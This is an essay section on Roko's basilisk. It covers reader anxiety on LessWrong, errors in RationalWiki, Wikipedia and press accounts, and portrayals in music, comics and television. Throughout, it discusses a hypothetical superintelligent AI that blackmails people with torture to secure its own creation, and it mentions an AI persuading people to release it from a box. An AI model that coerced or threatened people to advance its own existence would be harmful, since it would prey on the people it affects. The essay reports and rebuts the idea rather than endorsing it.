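People were still frightened after the ban ended. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, reported that about once a month LessWrong's moderators saw a new user who was worried about the basilisk or some other form of acausal blackmail. As a moderator, Raemon saw these posts directly, but the figure is an estimate and covers only people who chose to write to LessWrong. Raemon also knew roughly 100 people who took acausal trade seriously and were relaxed about it, so taking it seriously does not by itself make people afraid.

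There appears to be no clinical study of reactions to Roko's basilisk, and there is little research on related subjects. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) reviews the psychiatric literature and proposes five kinds of anxiety about AI, including fear of a future catastrophe. Jo thinks imagined scenarios and experts' warnings could strengthen this fear in people with no direct experience of AI, but does not regard AI anxiety as a separate diagnosis and found only limited evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms.

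Abramowitz, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *To Be or Not to Be—That Is the Obsession*, describe a closer match, a form of OCD they call understudied. People with it have persistent, intrusive doubts about unanswerable questions, such as what is real, whether they have free will, or what makes them who they are. Someone who cannot stop asking whether a future copy would really be them fits the description well, but that does not mean everyone the basilisk has frightened has OCD.

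### Silence, jokes and practical advice

For years LessWrong mostly left worried readers unanswered, because its ban covered rebuttals as well as the argument. Moderators still hold back some of these discussions, but for a different reason. One told an anxious newcomer that confused first posts about acausal blackmail were common and often not approved because, in the moderator's experience, no amount of clarification satisfied the people who wrote them.

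Others made jokes. One LessWrong user proposed "ontological rejection therapy", in which worried people would shout things meant to anger every conceivable god or future AI. The user's reasoning was that they would feel saner if nothing happened, and their friends would gain valuable data if something devoured them.

In another thread, a user argued that almost no real idea or image harms people merely by being perceived, leaving aside those prone to depression or OCD. Others asked why anyone would leave those people aside, since they were the ones at risk. One reader was angry at people who congratulated each other on finding the idea absurd when they had just been lucky, and wrote that information hazards "make you lie awake at night". The survey results support this reader, since an argument may do real harm to one person in ten even if it leaves the rest unmoved.

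RationalWiki made fun of the basilisk too, but it also offered the fullest early advice to frightened readers. Besides the objections to Roko's argument, its article says that nobody has to obey a decision theory, and that a person can drop one that leads to a terrible result. It also repeats a point from the science fiction writer Charles Stross. If a simple AI improves itself many times over until it becomes a superintelligence, people alive today will have only a remote part in creating it, so punishing them would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

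The rest of the advice is to spend time with people outside the community, talk about other things, and consider seeing a therapist. The editors expect therapists, especially at universities, to be familiar with scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having done wrong. They say other people have worked through the fear and calmed down. The emails may have stopped because the page helped, or just because worried readers could now look at it without writing to anyone.

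### Why another rebuttal may not help

In a LessWrong thread still active in January 2026, a user asked for one reasonably clear reason not to worry about the basilisk, one that would hold however deeply a person had already thought about it. Someone replied that no human could model a superintelligence well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff, but the user feared that a rough model might be enough. A second person said that rival AIs would make conflicting demands. The user thought the original basilisk was more likely than the others because more people had heard of it. The second person answered that an idea's fame among humans has almost no effect on which AI comes to exist.

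This was a good answer, but the discussion went on. The user listed six reasons people had given for not worrying, doubted most of them, and asked for more. When the other person suggested that the two of them had found their main disagreements, the user said they had hoped to achieve more. The user later wrote a long post answering the replies one by one.

The argument lends itself to repeated requests for reassurance, because nobody can check a threat from an AI that does not exist, and a reader can get around most rebuttals by changing a detail of the story. As in Pascal's mugging, lowering the probability may not be enough. If someone starts from Roko's odds of 1 in 500 and each good rebuttal halves the estimate, ten rebuttals bring it down to 1 in 512,000. That would be enough for most people, but someone who needs the risk to be zero will still want another rebuttal.

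Roko's argument also makes it frightening to look for reassurance. Since thinking about the AI is supposed to be dangerous, a reader may be afraid to study the rebuttals and equally afraid to stop before understanding them. Raemon reproduces Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation for worried readers, but an anxious reader may remember mainly that Yudkowsky was holding back other objections in case his reasoning had a flaw.

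Clinicians see a similar pattern in OCD. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains that reassurance makes a feared event seem less likely and shifts some of the responsibility to the person giving it. The relief is temporary, and in the long run seeking reassurance helps maintain the symptoms because it keeps people from learning that their fear was unfounded. This is only an analogy for the basilisk, but it fits what the moderators describe.

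*Extinction and beyond* discusses OCD fears that no experience can disprove. Its example is a patient who fears damnation for blasphemous thoughts and says a private prayer to cancel them. The therapist describes the thoughts and the damnation aloud, has the patient repeat some of the blasphemous statements, and records the exercise for use at home. The patient has to do the exercise without the prayer. For someone afraid of the basilisk, the equivalent of the prayer might be looking for one more rebuttal. The example is a generic illustration of treatment by a therapist, and nobody has tested the method on fear of the basilisk.

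One anxious user told a moderator that advice to think about something else was like telling a depressed person to be happy. The moderator instead compared the situation to a depressed person giving a particular reason why life is bad. A friend may refute the reason, but the person will still be depressed. Arguments can help, however, when someone is merely confused or has heard the threat and none of the objections.

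### Calm reassurance

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) tried to reassure people by changing how they pictured acausal trade. Several people had told Critch that the subject was a mental health hazard for someone they knew. Critch blamed this on poor framing, especially too much attention to the worst possible trades, and wrote that no powerful information hazard in the area survives careful reasoning. Critch meant this "to be comforting rather than dismissive".

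Critch argues that two distant civilisations could reach an agreement by simulating each other, but that each would use far fewer resources by reasoning about what the other would accept. It would be even more efficient to work out what many civilisations would accept and follow those norms, instead of bargaining with one partner at a time. Critch expects the norms to resemble ordinary morality, particularly respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home. On this view, a lone blackmailer is a poor model of how acausal relations would work.

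The theory is too uncertain to reassure everyone. Critch warns that an AI would not automatically discover or obey such norms. One commenter doubted that the norms would protect humans, who might not be advanced enough to count or might already have disqualified themselves by how they treat animals. The user who had asked for one clear reason thought Critch's argument was the most reasonable of the complicated ones, but had the same doubt.

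Raemon recommends Critch's idea as a more interesting subject for people who keep thinking about blackmail, but gives mostly practical advice. Raemon thinks many worried people are in an "anxiety loop" that more thinking prolongs. The suggestions include sleep, exercise, therapy, and asking a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, to understand it well enough to move on. Raemon guesses depression or anxiety that needs medical attention plays a part in over 30% of cases lasting more than a month.

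One commenter agreed that an AI probably cannot blackmail humans in this way but worried about blackmail between AIs once they exist. Raemon accepted that acausal trade was worth studying but did not think distressed people should try to contribute yet. Raemon compared their wish to contribute to wanting to text an ex at 2 a.m., which is probably a good idea only once the urge has weakened.

Raemon had never seen anyone go from very worried to not worried, and asked people who had recovered to explain what had helped. One reader who replied had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and recognised the anxiety loop from experience. Critch's essay had made the idea slightly scarier for this reader, who summarised it and asked others to correct any mistakes.

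## How RationalWiki and Wikipedia told the story

While LessWrong's ban lasted, RationalWiki was for several years the main source for what Roko had written. Volunteers run this wiki to debunk pseudoscience and religious fanaticism, usually in a mocking tone. Its editors saved and explained material that LessWrong's moderators were deleting, but they misunderstood what Roko wanted. Similar versions of the story appeared elsewhere.

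### From an anonymous note to the main source

RationalWiki's coverage began a few months after the deletion, when an anonymous editor added a short note to its article on LessWrong. The note, which LessWrong's own page *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, assured readers that "they really do believe that". The editor compared the idea to something from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories and wrote that knowing about it made it more likely to come true, but didn't mention donors, decision theory or CEV. The editor seems to have had little evidence beyond Yudkowsky's comments and the deletions, and judged what everyone on the site believed from one man's alarm.

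The passage grew into a separate article after frightened LessWrong readers began writing to RationalWiki for help. By March 2021, RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* had 96 references, including a copy of Roko's post and screenshots of Yudkowsky's replies. The editors also explained the ideas behind the post to people who had never visited LessWrong. *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, a 2018 article by the anthropologist Beth Singler, lists RationalWiki's copy as its source for the deleted post.

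One LessWrong user later recalled that RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results at the time, so journalists who looked up LessWrong soon came across the basilisk. It became the first thing many outsiders learned about the site.

RationalWiki's editors supported some of their claims better than others. They wrote that something like the basilisk was under active discussion inside SIAI by July 2010, but gave no source. The only evidence in their article is Roko's remark about the associate who had nightmares. They also listed a 2014 request from MIRI among the affair's after-effects and called it marketing, but the request was for stories about AI taking over the world, not about punishment.

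### RationalWiki's case against LessWrong

By 2021 RationalWiki's editors accepted that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorsed Roko's conclusion. Their best argument was that both still advocated "almost all of the premises that add up to it". The editors linked to essays in which Yudkowsky argued that a copy of you is you, and that many-worlds is clearly the right interpretation of quantum mechanics. He also taught readers to multiply the size of an outcome by its probability and to take the answer seriously. In 2007 he asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an enormous number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye, and he thought the torture was obviously the better choice. Someone who agrees with him cannot answer Roko just by saying that a good AI would never torture anyone, whatever the benefits.

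Supporters of the institute had also heard calculations like this in its fundraising appeals. In a talk that RationalWiki's editors cite, a speaker estimated that every $100 of funding saved about 800 lives. Anna Salamon, who worked on the institute's estimates, wrote in 2014 that her own figure had fallen since 2009 and that she would not call any particular calculation robust. A donor who believed the speaker's estimate could easily imagine an AI that cared a great deal about one more donation.

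The editors therefore had good evidence that Roko built his argument from ideas that Yudkowsky promoted in earnest. If combining several ideas leads to an absurd conclusion, at least one of them is probably wrong, and it is fair to ask the people who hold them which one. LessWrong users had answers to that question, but the ban hid them.

The word "almost" is the problem, because an argument fails if even one premise it needs is false. A person can believe that banks hold money, that money is useful and that guns frighten cashiers without coming close to approving of bank robbery. Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument because they had never accepted some of its steps, such as the claim that the AI would bother to carry out its threat. The editors also took their evidence mostly from Yudkowsky's essays, which are a poor guide to how many users agreed with him.

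Yudkowsky's reaction was the other part of their case. He had let plenty of silly posts pass, but he replied to this one angrily, using capital letters. At the end of his comment, which LessWrong's page preserves, he explained the capitals by saying that Roko had done something "that potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do extremely evil things. He seems to have seen some danger in the idea itself, as well as in its effect on nervous readers.

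LessWrong users argued about this in October 2015 under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Rob Bensinger's post confirming that the ban was over. One commenter thought it misleading to say that the community had rejected the argument, because Yudkowsky had found the idea plausible enough to ban when he could have replied that such hazards were obviously impossible. Another answered that people who work on safety take precautions against faults they do not expect to find, and gave the example of German nuclear power stations, which train their desk workers to avoid paper cuts.

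The nuclear example shows how someone could ban an idea without believing it. Yudkowsky's reaction is good evidence that he feared some version of the argument might work, as he later said, but it reveals little about other users, many of whom were refuting Roko when Yudkowsky deleted the thread.

RationalWiki's editors quoted one question from the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, which asked whether people had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. They took the answers as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern", but that question cannot measure ongoing concern because it also counts people who are no longer anxious. The editors left out the survey's question about current worry, to which very few people said yes, and its finding that most people who answered thought the argument was incorrect.

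### Bensinger's correction

Bensinger's most important correction concerned Roko's purpose. In 2015, RationalWiki's editors introduced the basilisk as "an argument used to try and suggest" that people should adopt certain beliefs about future technology, or even donate money. Bensinger replied that Roko had wanted the opposite. When a commenter in the original discussion told Roko that threats of torture would be more likely to bring a mob to the institute's gates than donations, Roko agreed, said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and asked for a different plan for the AI.

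Bensinger explained the mistake as confusing the statement "if P, then Q" with an argument for Q. Suppose a surveyor tells a homeowner, "If you knock down this wall, the ceiling will fall in." Someone who knows that builders have already started on the wall may conclude that the ceiling will fall, but the surveyor hasn't argued that it will. The surveyor is advising the homeowner to leave the wall alone, so it would be absurd to report that the surveyor wants the ceiling to come down.

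Roko's reasoning can take the same form. If an AI that pursues CEV is benevolent, then a benevolent AI would torture its own supporters. No benevolent AI would do that, so an AI that pursues CEV is not benevolent. People who retold the story kept the "if P, then Q" part and added their own conclusion that everyone had better start helping.

The mistake made the accusation against LessWrong much more serious. As Bensinger pointed out, using bad philosophy to extort money is far worse than owning a blog where somebody once posted it. He also observed that the accusers never named anyone who had used Roko's argument to raise money. RationalWiki's editors still gave no example in 2021.

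Bensinger guessed that careful readers got this wrong because Roko's post was too dense, part of the argument was in the comments, and people were tempted to treat a strange idea as a familiar religious one. Roko's lottery-ticket plan probably contributed too. It offered donors a cheap way to meet the AI's demand, so anyone who read only the post could reasonably think that he wanted people to comply. Bensinger's reading depends on the comments, where Roko made his aim clear. But even the post alone makes a poor appeal for funds, since almost every lottery ticket would have earned the institute nothing.

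By March 2021, RationalWiki's editors had dropped the phrase "an argument used", but their introduction still presented the basilisk as a reason to support AI development. Further down, they correctly explained that Roko had wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV, and they quoted his request to change it. Someone who read only the introduction would have come away with the wrong account.

### How errors passed from one writer to another

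Bensinger gave two examples of other outlets reversing the argument. A writer at Outer Places reported that Roko wanted everyone to work "to appease an omnipotent AI". Business Insider's version ended with the moral that you had "better help the robots", because they would kill you for preventing them from improving the world. It also got the punishment and the offence wrong, since Roko's AI would torture people for giving too little.

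Bensinger called the process citogenesis. In the usual form, someone adds an unsupported claim to a wiki, a journalist copies it, and the wiki's editors then cite the journalist as independent confirmation. Bensinger's examples show at most the first two of these steps. He said he was reconstructing the sequence, and he did not show that either outlet had used RationalWiki. Their writers could have made the mistake on their own, since most threats ask people to comply.

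LessWrong users also complained that one person had administrator rights on both RationalWiki and Wikipedia. They accused him of making claims on RationalWiki and then, on Wikipedia, citing press reports that had repeated them. Working on both sites would make this kind of circular sourcing easier, but the users gave no detailed example from the basilisk story.

In October 2021, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong claimed that Yudkowsky had reported that Roko's post caused nervous breakdowns among readers. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited and found that none supported this. The closest was a 2012 New York Observer article, which repeated a rumour about a single reader. The online magazine Slate had since published a stronger version, and a blog post called *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes Slate's wording as evidence about the rationalist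 community.

| Source | Who suffered | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Roko, July 2010 | One SIAI associate | Terrible nightmares |
| Yudkowsky's ban notice, July 2010 | "At least some readers" | Psychological damage |
| New York Observer, 2012 | One reader, according to rumour | A nervous breakdown |
| Slate, 2014, citing Yudkowsky | Several LessWrong users | Nightmares that brought them to the point of breakdown |
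| Wikipedia's LessWrong article, October 2021, citing Yudkowsky | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns |

Yudkowsky did claim in the ban notice that several people had come to harm, and Wikipedia's editors exaggerated that claim. The former administrator thought the whole chain went back to Roko's remark about the associate, which doesn't account for the notice. Part of the confusion may also come from Yudkowsky's angry comment, which begins by quoting Roko's remark about nightmares. A reader commenting under Bensinger's post mistook the quotation for Yudkowsky's own words, and Bensinger had to correct the mistake.

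The two sides of the 2021 discussion also disagreed about the burden of proof. One user insisted that nobody could meet Wikipedia's standard of evidence for removing the claim. The former administrator replied that this was backwards, because Wikipedia's rules require good evidence for including a claim, and editors can remove one without disproving it.

### The basilisk on Wikipedia

The same discussion was part of a longer disagreement about how much space the basilisk deserved in Wikipedia's article on LessWrong. One LessWrong user complained that it had been the only discussion topic the article mentioned, so a newcomer would think the site was about little else. The article's emphasis can reasonably be defended, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to follow what independent publications cover, and journalists found a forbidden idea about torture more interesting than essays on how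 to reason. But editors who follow that coverage closely also end up giving each topic about as much weight as journalists did.

In April 2021, Wikipedia's editors debated whether to delete a separate article on the basilisk. They decided to redirect it to the article on LessWrong, which tied the argument even more closely to the site. The separate article later returned. Many of its references have access dates between March and November 2022, which suggests that editors did much of the rebuilding that year. The article appeared on Wikipedia's main page in November 2022, twelve years after Yudkowsky tried to stop LessWrong's readers from discussing the idea.

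The table compares Bensinger's three corrections with the two wikis' later accounts.

| Bensinger's correction, 2015 | RationalWiki, March 2021 | Wikipedia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users generally rejected the argument | Editors mention the refutations, but write that some users take the argument "quite seriously" | Editors quote Gwern's estimate that only a few users took it very seriously |
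| Roko was arguing against building such an AI | The opening has this backwards, and a later passage has it right | Editors report this as Bensinger's view, and elsewhere write the reverse |
| Decision theorists disagree about problems like these | Editors describe TDT as unfinished and built for odd cases | Editors explain two of the standard problems, with little on the academic dispute |

The Wikipedia article attributes the second correction to Bensinger, as though it were his interpretation, but Roko's own comments confirm it. In a later passage on Pascal's wager, the article states without attribution that under Roko's argument "a rational person should contribute" to creating the AI. The article therefore still contains the mistake Bensinger described in 2015, a few paragraphs below his correction.

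The editors also make Yudkowsky's 2010 response look clearer than it was. Right after reporting that he called Roko an idiot, they write that he rejected the idea because a friendly AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed, but the source they cite is a Reddit comment he wrote in 2014. If he had made that argument plainly in his first reply, far fewer people would have thought he believed in the basilisk.

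Wikipedia's account of frightened readers has moved from one extreme towards the other. By March 2026, the opening of its article *Roko's basilisk* mentioned that reports of panicked users had later been dismissed. The current version describes those reports as exaggerated or inconsequential. That is fair to most LessWrong users, but not to the few who worried for months.

Wikipedia's editors have also changed their sources. They now cite LessWrong's own page on the basilisk 12 times and Slate's article 10 times, and do not cite RationalWiki at all. LessWrong's page is more accurate about what Roko meant, but it is no more neutral than RationalWiki's because it is the community's account of its own embarrassment. Its frequent use suggests that some of the people writing about the affair would have read a plain explanation if one had been published in 2010.

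Wikipedia's article on LessWrong has also improved. Its editors have replaced the mention of nervous breakdowns with a statement that Yudkowsky was concerned about distress to readers, and the article now also covers effective altruism, AI research and the site's essays on reasoning. But the paragraph on the basilisk still leaves out that most users rejected the argument and that Roko meant it as a criticism.

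## Press coverage and popular culture

Roko's basilisk reached a general audience on 17 July 2014, when Slate published "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" by its technology columnist David Auerbach. People outside LessWrong were already laughing at the story. A month earlier, in a MetaFilter thread called *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), one commenter said LessWrong's users sounded as if they thought they were living in a novel by Greg Egan, who writes science fiction about simulated minds. But Slate had many more readers, and journalists were still repeating its headline years later.

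### Auerbach's article in Slate

Auerbach opened with a mock warning that reading on "may commit you to an eternity of suffering and torment". He compared the basilisk to internet ghost stories such as Slender Man and to the cursed videotape in the film *The Ring*. He called the AI "evil, godlike" and, a little later, "somewhat malevolent", so his readers learned only that they had to help an evil AI or suffer. Roko's first readers had found his post interesting because it claimed that even a good AI might torture people, and that its designers should therefore change their plans.

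Auerbach explained the decision theory at greater length than most later journalists. After describing Newcomb's problem, he imagined the basilisk offering two boxes of its own. Taking both means devoting your life to creating the AI, and anyone who takes only the second box finds eternal torment inside. To explain why timeless decision theory might lead someone to obey, Auerbach suggested that you may already be in the basilisk's simulation. His version therefore didn't require readers to care about a future copy of themselves, as Roko's did, because they might be the copy.

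That makes the threat feel closer, but it creates a problem that Auerbach did not mention. If you are in the AI's simulation, the AI already exists, and nothing you do there can create it sooner. It would have a reason to punish you only if the original person had foreseen the punishment. This again raises the question of whether the AI would bother to carry out its threat.

Auerbach described Yudkowsky's position better than many later writers. He said Yudkowsky had banned the subject because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he believed in the basilisk. He also understood that blackmail makes sense only against people who give in to it, so on this theory a person's own reasoning creates the danger. One LessWrong user thought his account of Newcomb's problem was clear enough for a grandmother to follow, and considered the article the best free publicity the site could expect.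 Another pointed out that the predictor might not need to simulate the universe to guess which box someone would take.

Auerbach left out the main objections to Roko's argument, which are that the AI would do best by bluffing and that a person can refuse to give in to blackmail. Both objections work even if timeless decision theory (TDT) is right, so readers who find TDT convincing needed to know them. His only reassurance was that the basilisk poses no threat to people who reject the theories behind it, which is little comfort to those readers.

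Auerbach was also vague about who believed the argument. He wrote that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it" just after naming the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as backers of Yudkowsky's institute. Readers could easily infer that both men feared the basilisk, but he gave no evidence that either did. Later he claimed only that "at least some" LessWrong members accepted all the premises, without naming or counting any.

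Rob Bensinger replied in 2015 that Auerbach's article had glossed over how many LessWrong users, if any, believed the argument, although Auerbach's criticism depended on that number. A 2016 survey of LessWrong readers partly supports both men, because some respondents believed the argument but most of those who answered rejected it.

Bensinger also worried that the joking tone of such articles would mislead people who had never heard of decision theory. He compared this to an attack on string theory written for people who don't know what string theory is. Even if the attack were justified, he argued, it should not leave readers thinking that only hobbyists on a physics forum discuss the subject. This criticism is less fair to Auerbach's article than to others, since Auerbach said that Newcomb's problem had baffled decision theorists and mentioned a philosophical book that uses a variant of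 TDT.

The article's most insulting line was that believing in the basilisk "may simply be a 'referendum on autism,' as a friend put it". Bensinger took this to mean that many LessWrong users accepted Roko's reasoning because they were autistic. Auerbach hedged the remark and attributed it to a friend, but he offered nothing to support it. He also hadn't shown that more than a few people held the belief he was trying to explain.

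The later survey does not support the remark, since it linked autism to feeling anxious about the basilisk, which is different from believing in it. A LessWrong user who described the person most upset by the basilisk had the impression that this person was not autistic, felt very strong emotions, and was prone to anxiety and obsession.

Auerbach's broader criticism, which does not depend on whether anyone believed Roko, was that he worried less about the basilisk than about "people who believe themselves to have transcended conventional morality". His main evidence was that Yudkowsky preferred one person being tortured to countless people getting a speck of dust in the eye. He added that Yudkowsky and other transhumanists were attracting prestige and money from rich people in technology, and that messianic ambitions, belief in one's own infallibility and a lot of cash never work out well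 together. He then imagined how such a person might deal with a columnist whose article would have destroyed minds and delayed a friendly AI, and begged Yudkowsky not to torture him.

Yudkowsky had defended that preference, so this criticism has a better basis than the claim about believers. But LessWrong users complained that Auerbach had ignored other essays in which Yudkowsky argued that, for human beings, the ends do not justify the means. One user admitted that the site's message was mixed and feared that, overall, it encouraged people to trust rough calculations of harms and benefits. Auerbach had found a tension in Yudkowsky's writing, but an opinion about a hypothetical choice is weak evidence of how someone would treat a real person.

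### Headlines that frighten and mock

Slate's full headline, which Beth Singler cites in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, ends with the question of why techno-futurists are so freaked out. The first part leads readers to expect something terrifying, and the second encourages them to laugh at the people who are terrified. Readers can enjoy a horror story without feeling foolish because other people are the ones who believe it.

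Headlines used a similar mixture of horror and gossip in May 2018, when Elon Musk and the Canadian musician Grimes appeared in public as a couple and the press reported that a pun on the basilisk had brought them together. Live Science published *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date*. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, ran a calmer piece whose headline called the basilisk a "philosophical thought experiment". The Next Web republished that piece as *This creepy thought experiment about a serpent king* (2018). The serpent king is the basilisk of medieval legend, which has no part in Roko's argument.

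Auerbach's headline also gave the basilisk a lasting reputation as the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and by 2018 writers were treating that description as general opinion. In May of that year, Daniel Oberhaus wrote in Vice that people so often called it that because anyone who had read about it was "technically implicated". That November, a columnist in the Scottish newspaper The Herald gave the same reason in almost the same sentence, but wrote "personally implicated" instead.

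The table compares seven articles, including a column in the Canadian magazine Maclean's and an explainer by James Felton on the popular science site IFLScience.

| Article | Approach | The threat as readers meet it | Objections to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate, July 2014 | Mock warning, long explanation and ridicule | An evil AI tortures people who do not help create it | None, except that people who reject the premises are safe |
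| Vice, May 2018 | Explanation with jokes | An AI built for human good kills people who did not help | A mention of unspecified "technical obstacles" |
| Live Science, May 2018 | Mock warning and explanation | An AI built for the common good torments people who knew and did not help | Yudkowsky's view that an AI designed in humanity's interests would not torture people |
| The Conversation, May 2018 | Mostly explanation | An all-powerful AI punishes people to discourage resistance | None |
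| Maclean's, May 2018 | Mock warning and ridicule | An AI blackmails people with the threat of torture | The AI would gain nothing by spending resources on torture once it existed |
| The Herald, November 2018 | Warning and ridicule | An AI that simulates many universes removes people who know about it and do nothing | None |
| IFLScience, March 2025 | Warning headline, then mostly explanation | A benevolent AI punishes people who knew and gave too little | Carrying out the punishment would use extra resources |

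None of the seven writers reported that Roko wanted a different kind of AI. Business Insider had gone further in 2014 and told readers they had better help the robots. Stephanie Pappas of Live Science quoted from RationalWiki's copy of the post but left out Roko's purpose, perhaps because he had stated it most clearly in the comments. None of the seven came closer to reporting it than Felton, who quoted the central passage at length and wrote that the argument exposes problems in AI and game theory.

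The Maclean's columnist stated the main objection in one sentence, then kept joking about having doomed the magazine's readers. Journalists could therefore write articles that were both entertaining and useful. Felton also gave the objection, near the end of his article, although his headline warned readers that they might regret reading about the basilisk.

The mock warnings exaggerated even the danger that Yudkowsky had feared in 2010. Pappas told readers that just by reading about the possibility, "you've doomed yourself. (Sorry.)" She quoted Yudkowsky's warning about people who thought about such AIs in detail, but omitted the end of his sentence, where he doubted that any of them knew enough. That doubt would have been more useful to an anxious reader than her apology. Most of her readers presumably took the warning as a joke, and nobody seems to have measured how many people such articles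 frightened.

Some of the articles changed the argument in other ways. In Oberhaus's article for Vice, the AI kills people instead of torturing copies of them. It could kill only people who were still alive when it arrived, so this version drops the threat to the dead and the question of whether a copy of you is you. The columnist at The Herald dated the post to 2011, called Yudkowsky "she" and wrote that Roko had finally revealed that the AI rewards people who help to build it. The columnist also wrote that forums for scientists and academics contained many confessions from people tormented by the idea, but didn't name a forum or a person.

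Felton made a subtler mistake in 2025, attributing Roko's remark about nightmares at SIAI to Yudkowsky, who had only quoted it. A LessWrong reader had made the same mistake ten years earlier. It makes Roko's unconfirmed report look like a statement by the institute's founder.

*Redux*, a post on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, is kinder to nervous readers. After some mock terror, the writer soon calls the basilisk stupid and promises that it is safe to keep reading. The post doesn't explain why Roko's argument fails, though a commenter supplied the main objection. Another commenter said that the writer had misrepresented Yudkowsky, and that he didn't take the basilisk seriously but had banned it because some people were badly affected. The writer replied that Yudkowsky must either take it seriously as an information hazard or not. But a false idea can still upset people, and the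 post quotes Yudkowsky's claim that Roko's idea had done so.

### xkcd and a more sympathetic book

The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk in November 2014, four months after the Slate article. In the strip, a man explains that a box contains a superintelligent AI, which could supposedly talk anyone into letting it out. His friend opens the box, and the AI angrily demands to go back inside. The basilisk appears only in the comic's hover text, where the cartoonist, Randall Munroe, jokes that he is working to bring about an AI that will forever torment everyone who failed to make fun of "the Roko's Basilisk people".

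Munroe kept the structure of the threat and changed only what the AI demands. His joke is a short version of the objection about rival AIs, since an AI that punishes people for not laughing is as easy to imagine as one that punishes them for not donating. Readers could enjoy the joke without knowing decision theory, but Munroe also treated "the Roko's Basilisk people" as a real group of believers.

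The joke became the usual way to refer to the subject. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, called the basilisk "basically a meme used to mock" LessWrong, or tech geeks more broadly, and said it was unclear how seriously people had taken it.

The British science journalist Tom Chivers wrote more sympathetically about the community in his 2019 book *The AI Does Not Hate You*. He was interested in its members and their disagreements as well as its strangest idea. One passage describes how arguments over the community's politics "blew up in spectacular style" at the end of 2014 on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Chivers counted as a member. Aaronson quotes the passage in *Book Review* and describes the dispute as one between people who care greatly about truth and critics who denounce anyone with a link to an ideological enemy.

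Chivers described the basilisk as an AI that offers not to torture a perfect copy of your mind for billions of subjective years if you work to create it as quickly as possible. He also explained that people would care about this threat because the argument assumes a perfect copy "would essentially be you", a premise many newspaper versions leave out. Like those versions, though, this passage describes a threat meant to make people work on AI and omits Roko's proposal to change the AI's design.

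Sympathetic writers cannot control how other people use their explanations. In July 2026, the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* reproduced an argument by Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who quoted Chivers's explanation and called the belief "unhinged". Chivers had explained what the argument would mean if it worked, but Brown used his words as evidence of what people believe.

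### Grimes, Musk and "We Appreciate Power"

Grimes joked about the basilisk in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood", well before the press noticed. The video includes a character called Rococo Basilisk, a pun on Roko's name and the ornate eighteenth-century French style. The character wears elaborate wigs and dresses and ends up stabbed and covered in blood on a tennis court. Grimes told Fuse, a music television channel, that the character was "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but was also a bit like Marie Antoinette. She kept the punishment from Roko's idea, but the video doesn't explain what the character did wrong or what the AI would gain by torturing her.

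The gossip column Page Six reported that Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, looked it up and found that Grimes had used it three years earlier. He wrote to her, and she later said he was the first person to understand the joke. On 7 May he tweeted the words "Rococo basilisk" without explaining the argument, and that evening the two attended the Met Gala in New York together.

Roko's original post also mentioned Musk, according to Live Science, as someone "single-handedly changing the faces of high-impact industries". Pappas thought this would lead the AI to favor Musk, though he was warning at the time that AI could become an "immortal dictator".

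The romance introduced the basilisk to people who would never have read an article about decision theory. Some writers worked the couple into the argument. The Maclean's columnist asked whether a future AI had arranged the relationship to spread its threat, since even a column about celebrity dating now exposed readers to it. The joke depends on the idea that hearing about the basilisk is dangerous, the same idea that had made LessWrong's ban so interesting to outsiders.

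Grimes returned to the subject later in 2018 with "We Appreciate Power", a song in the voice of a pop group that makes propaganda for AI. Her press release promised that "future General AI overlords" would see that listeners had supported their message and would be "less likely to delete your offspring". This keeps more of Roko's argument than the video does, because a future AI will look back at how people behaved, and they can protect themselves by helping its cause now. However, the AI would punish their children, so the threat does not depend on believing that a copy of a dead person is the same person.

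The song also makes obeying the AI very easy. Roko had suggested that a donor could satisfy the AI for the price of a lottery ticket, and Grimes's listeners only have to play a song they might enjoy anyway. An AI with a serious use for the threat would demand more, because playing the song does almost nothing to bring the AI into existence.

### Television and jokes about good behaviour

HBO's comedy *Silicon Valley* used the argument in April 2018, shortly before Musk's tweet. In the episode "Facial Recognition", the programmer Gilfoyle explains the basilisk and decides that he had better help with an AI project, because if powerful AI is inevitable, it will punish people who did not help it. The scene keeps the threat and the selfish motive but reverses Roko's advice.

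Gilfoyle's assumption that the AI is inevitable also weakens his argument. A threat is useful to the AI only if the help it produces makes enough difference to when the AI arrives or what it is like. If the AI will arrive with or without Gilfoyle, it gains little by frightening him and even less by punishing him afterwards. Roko could avoid this problem because his donors were supposed to improve humanity's chances of getting a safe AI at all.

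The 2025 *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything" refers to the basilisk. In the 1990s, a video game reviewer becomes devoted to a game whose small creatures are a new form of digital life. He spends decades building better hardware for them and finally gives them a way to reach the rest of humanity. As in Roko's argument, a human devotes his life to helping an artificial intelligence gain power, but he acts out of love for the creatures, not because of a threat. The episode also reverses the roles of tormentor and victim, as an acquaintance of the reviewer torments the digital beings for fun.

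Some jokes about Roko's basilisk require no knowledge of the argument beyond its name and its connection to AI. Users of the social network X noticed that the chief wearables officer of EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses containing Meta's AI, was called Rocco Basilico. According to Know Your Meme, a post introducing him as "rokos basilisk", a man making artificial intelligence to wear on your body, received more than 10,000 likes in a day.

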